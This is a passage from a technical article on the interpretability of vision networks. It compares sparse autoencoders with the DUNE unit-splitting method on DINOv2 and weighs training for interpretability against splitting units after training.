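They recommend predicting the result of a removal in detail beforehand. For example, one could predict that removing a head filter lowers accuracy on photographs that show a head, and lowers it more if the filter responds more selectively to heads. If the network instead represents heads by a mixture of filters, removing that mixture should lower accuracy more than removing any single filter. The removal tests for class-specific filters only show that recognising a plane depends on the plane filters, not which part or property of the plane those filters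 detect.

### Sparse autoencoders for vision

The main alternative to a penalty is to leave the network unchanged and split its mixed units afterwards. A sparse autoencoder encodes a layer's activations $a$ as a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds them as $Dz$. In its basic form, training minimizes

$$\lVert a - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The matrix $D$ is called a dictionary, and each of its columns is a mixture of the original units that should represent one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* explains why this could work. If features are sparse and their directions are known, one can very likely "unfold" a layer's activations into those of a larger layer without superposition. But the autoencoder has to learn the directions, and it is not guaranteed to find the right ones.

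The original network doesn't change, so it cannot move information to where the penalty doesn't apply. But the autoencoder can leave information out, and the features then don't describe whatever is in the error $a - Dz$. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for seven types of sparse autoencoder on the vision transformer DINOv2. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.3% to between 77.6% and 82.9% for six of the seven. The seventh kept nearly all the accuracy, but the images that activated each of its features were less alike than those that activated each original unit.

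Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to several kinds of vision model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies them to image encoders, models that combine images with text, and image generators, where changing a feature can steer the generated image. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) includes ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and tests whether features matter by deleting them and measuring the loss of accuracy.

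### DUNE

DUNE, the method that Bağcı and colleagues propose, splits a unit without any reconstruction error. It relies on the fact that a unit's output, before the activation function, is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the image locations that activate the unit most.
2. For each location, calculate how much every unit in the layer below contributed, and group locations with similar contributions. Each group counts as a concept.
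3. Create one subunit per concept. If a lower unit matters clearly more for some concepts than for the rest, its weight goes to their subunits. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.
4. Add up the subunits to recover the original output.

Take a filter with weights of 2 for whiskers, 3 for claws and 1 for fur. Whiskers matter only for heads and claws only for legs, while fur matters for both, so each subunit gets half of its weight:

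| Image | Whiskers, claws, fur | Original filter | Head subunit | Leg subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2, 0, 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Legs | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The subunits add up to the original filter on every image, so the network's predictions stay the same. This would be true however the weights were divided, so it does not show that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues therefore also divided the weights at random as a control, and the resulting subunits did much worse on all three of their interpretability measures.

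These are some of the results on DINOv2. Coherence measures how similar a unit's most activating images are according to the model itself. Predictability measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over all images, including those that activate it only weakly.

| Units | Coherence | Predictability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Top-k sparse autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 |
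| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

DUNE only slightly outperformed the best autoencoder on predictability. In a third test, in which language models judged the images, DUNE came second to an older method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. That method reduced accuracy to 78.3%. On a small language model, some sparse autoencoders beat DUNE on three of four interpretability measures, but these results depended heavily on how strong a response had to be to count as active.

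Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether the subunits affect the output in ways that match their names. In a model that captions images, they tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from the captions by suppressing the subunits that made the model answer yes to "Is there a cake in the image?". At the best setting, the object disappeared from 69% of captions and 56% of the other objects remained. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the best sparse autoencoder and 0.23 for the original units. The subunits clearly influence the captions, but suppressing them also removes many objects that should remain. Passing the activations through the Archetypal autoencoder without suppressing anything removed a fifth of the other objects.

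DUNE depends on different concepts reaching a unit through different units in the layer below. If a lower unit already responds to both cats and cars, the contributions look the same for both, and DUNE cannot separate them. The method also covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions so far, which excludes the 3×3 filters of VGG, the architecture used in many of the penalty experiments. A related 2025 method by Hesse and colleagues splits the channels of convolutional networks, but it needs labels and leaves one unit that cannot be interpreted.

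### Training for clarity or splitting afterwards

DUNE does not reduce accuracy, and neither does a sparse autoencoder if researchers use it only to inspect the network. A penalty often does reduce accuracy. PICNN, for example, lost 6.4 points with 200 classes. A penalty also requires training or retraining the network, which takes a lot of computation for large models, whereas splitting works on networks already in use. DUNE took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor for a single layer of DINOv2.

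A supporter of penalties could reply that splitting describes a network but cannot improve it. If a network recognises cows by the grass behind them, a clean grass feature reveals the problem but doesn't fix it. Training can change what a network relies on, and it made the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN less dependent on backgrounds. Splitting also gives people more units to examine. At the size used in the comparison, DINOv2's 768 units became about 6,000, and DUNE can create several subunits for the same concept. Elhage and colleagues likewise expected that avoiding superposition during training, where possible, would be easier than undoing it later.

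The best reply in favor of splitting is that a penalty changes the network it is supposed to explain. The explanation then describes a different network, often a less accurate one, that was trained to score well on one particular measure of interpretability. A good score is more informative when the network was trained only for its task. This argument is strong for anyone who has to explain an existing network. It matters less to someone who can choose which network to deploy and would accept a small loss of accuracy, provided that independent tests confirm the gain in clarity.

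Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a ResNet-18 trained with a method that produces both monosemantic and polysemantic features, and fits a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units, 16 of which are active at a time. Giving the monosemantic features more weight in the reconstruction raised the share of each unit's most activating images that belong to a single class. Like the selectivity index, this measure favours class detectors, whichever parts of the object they respond to.
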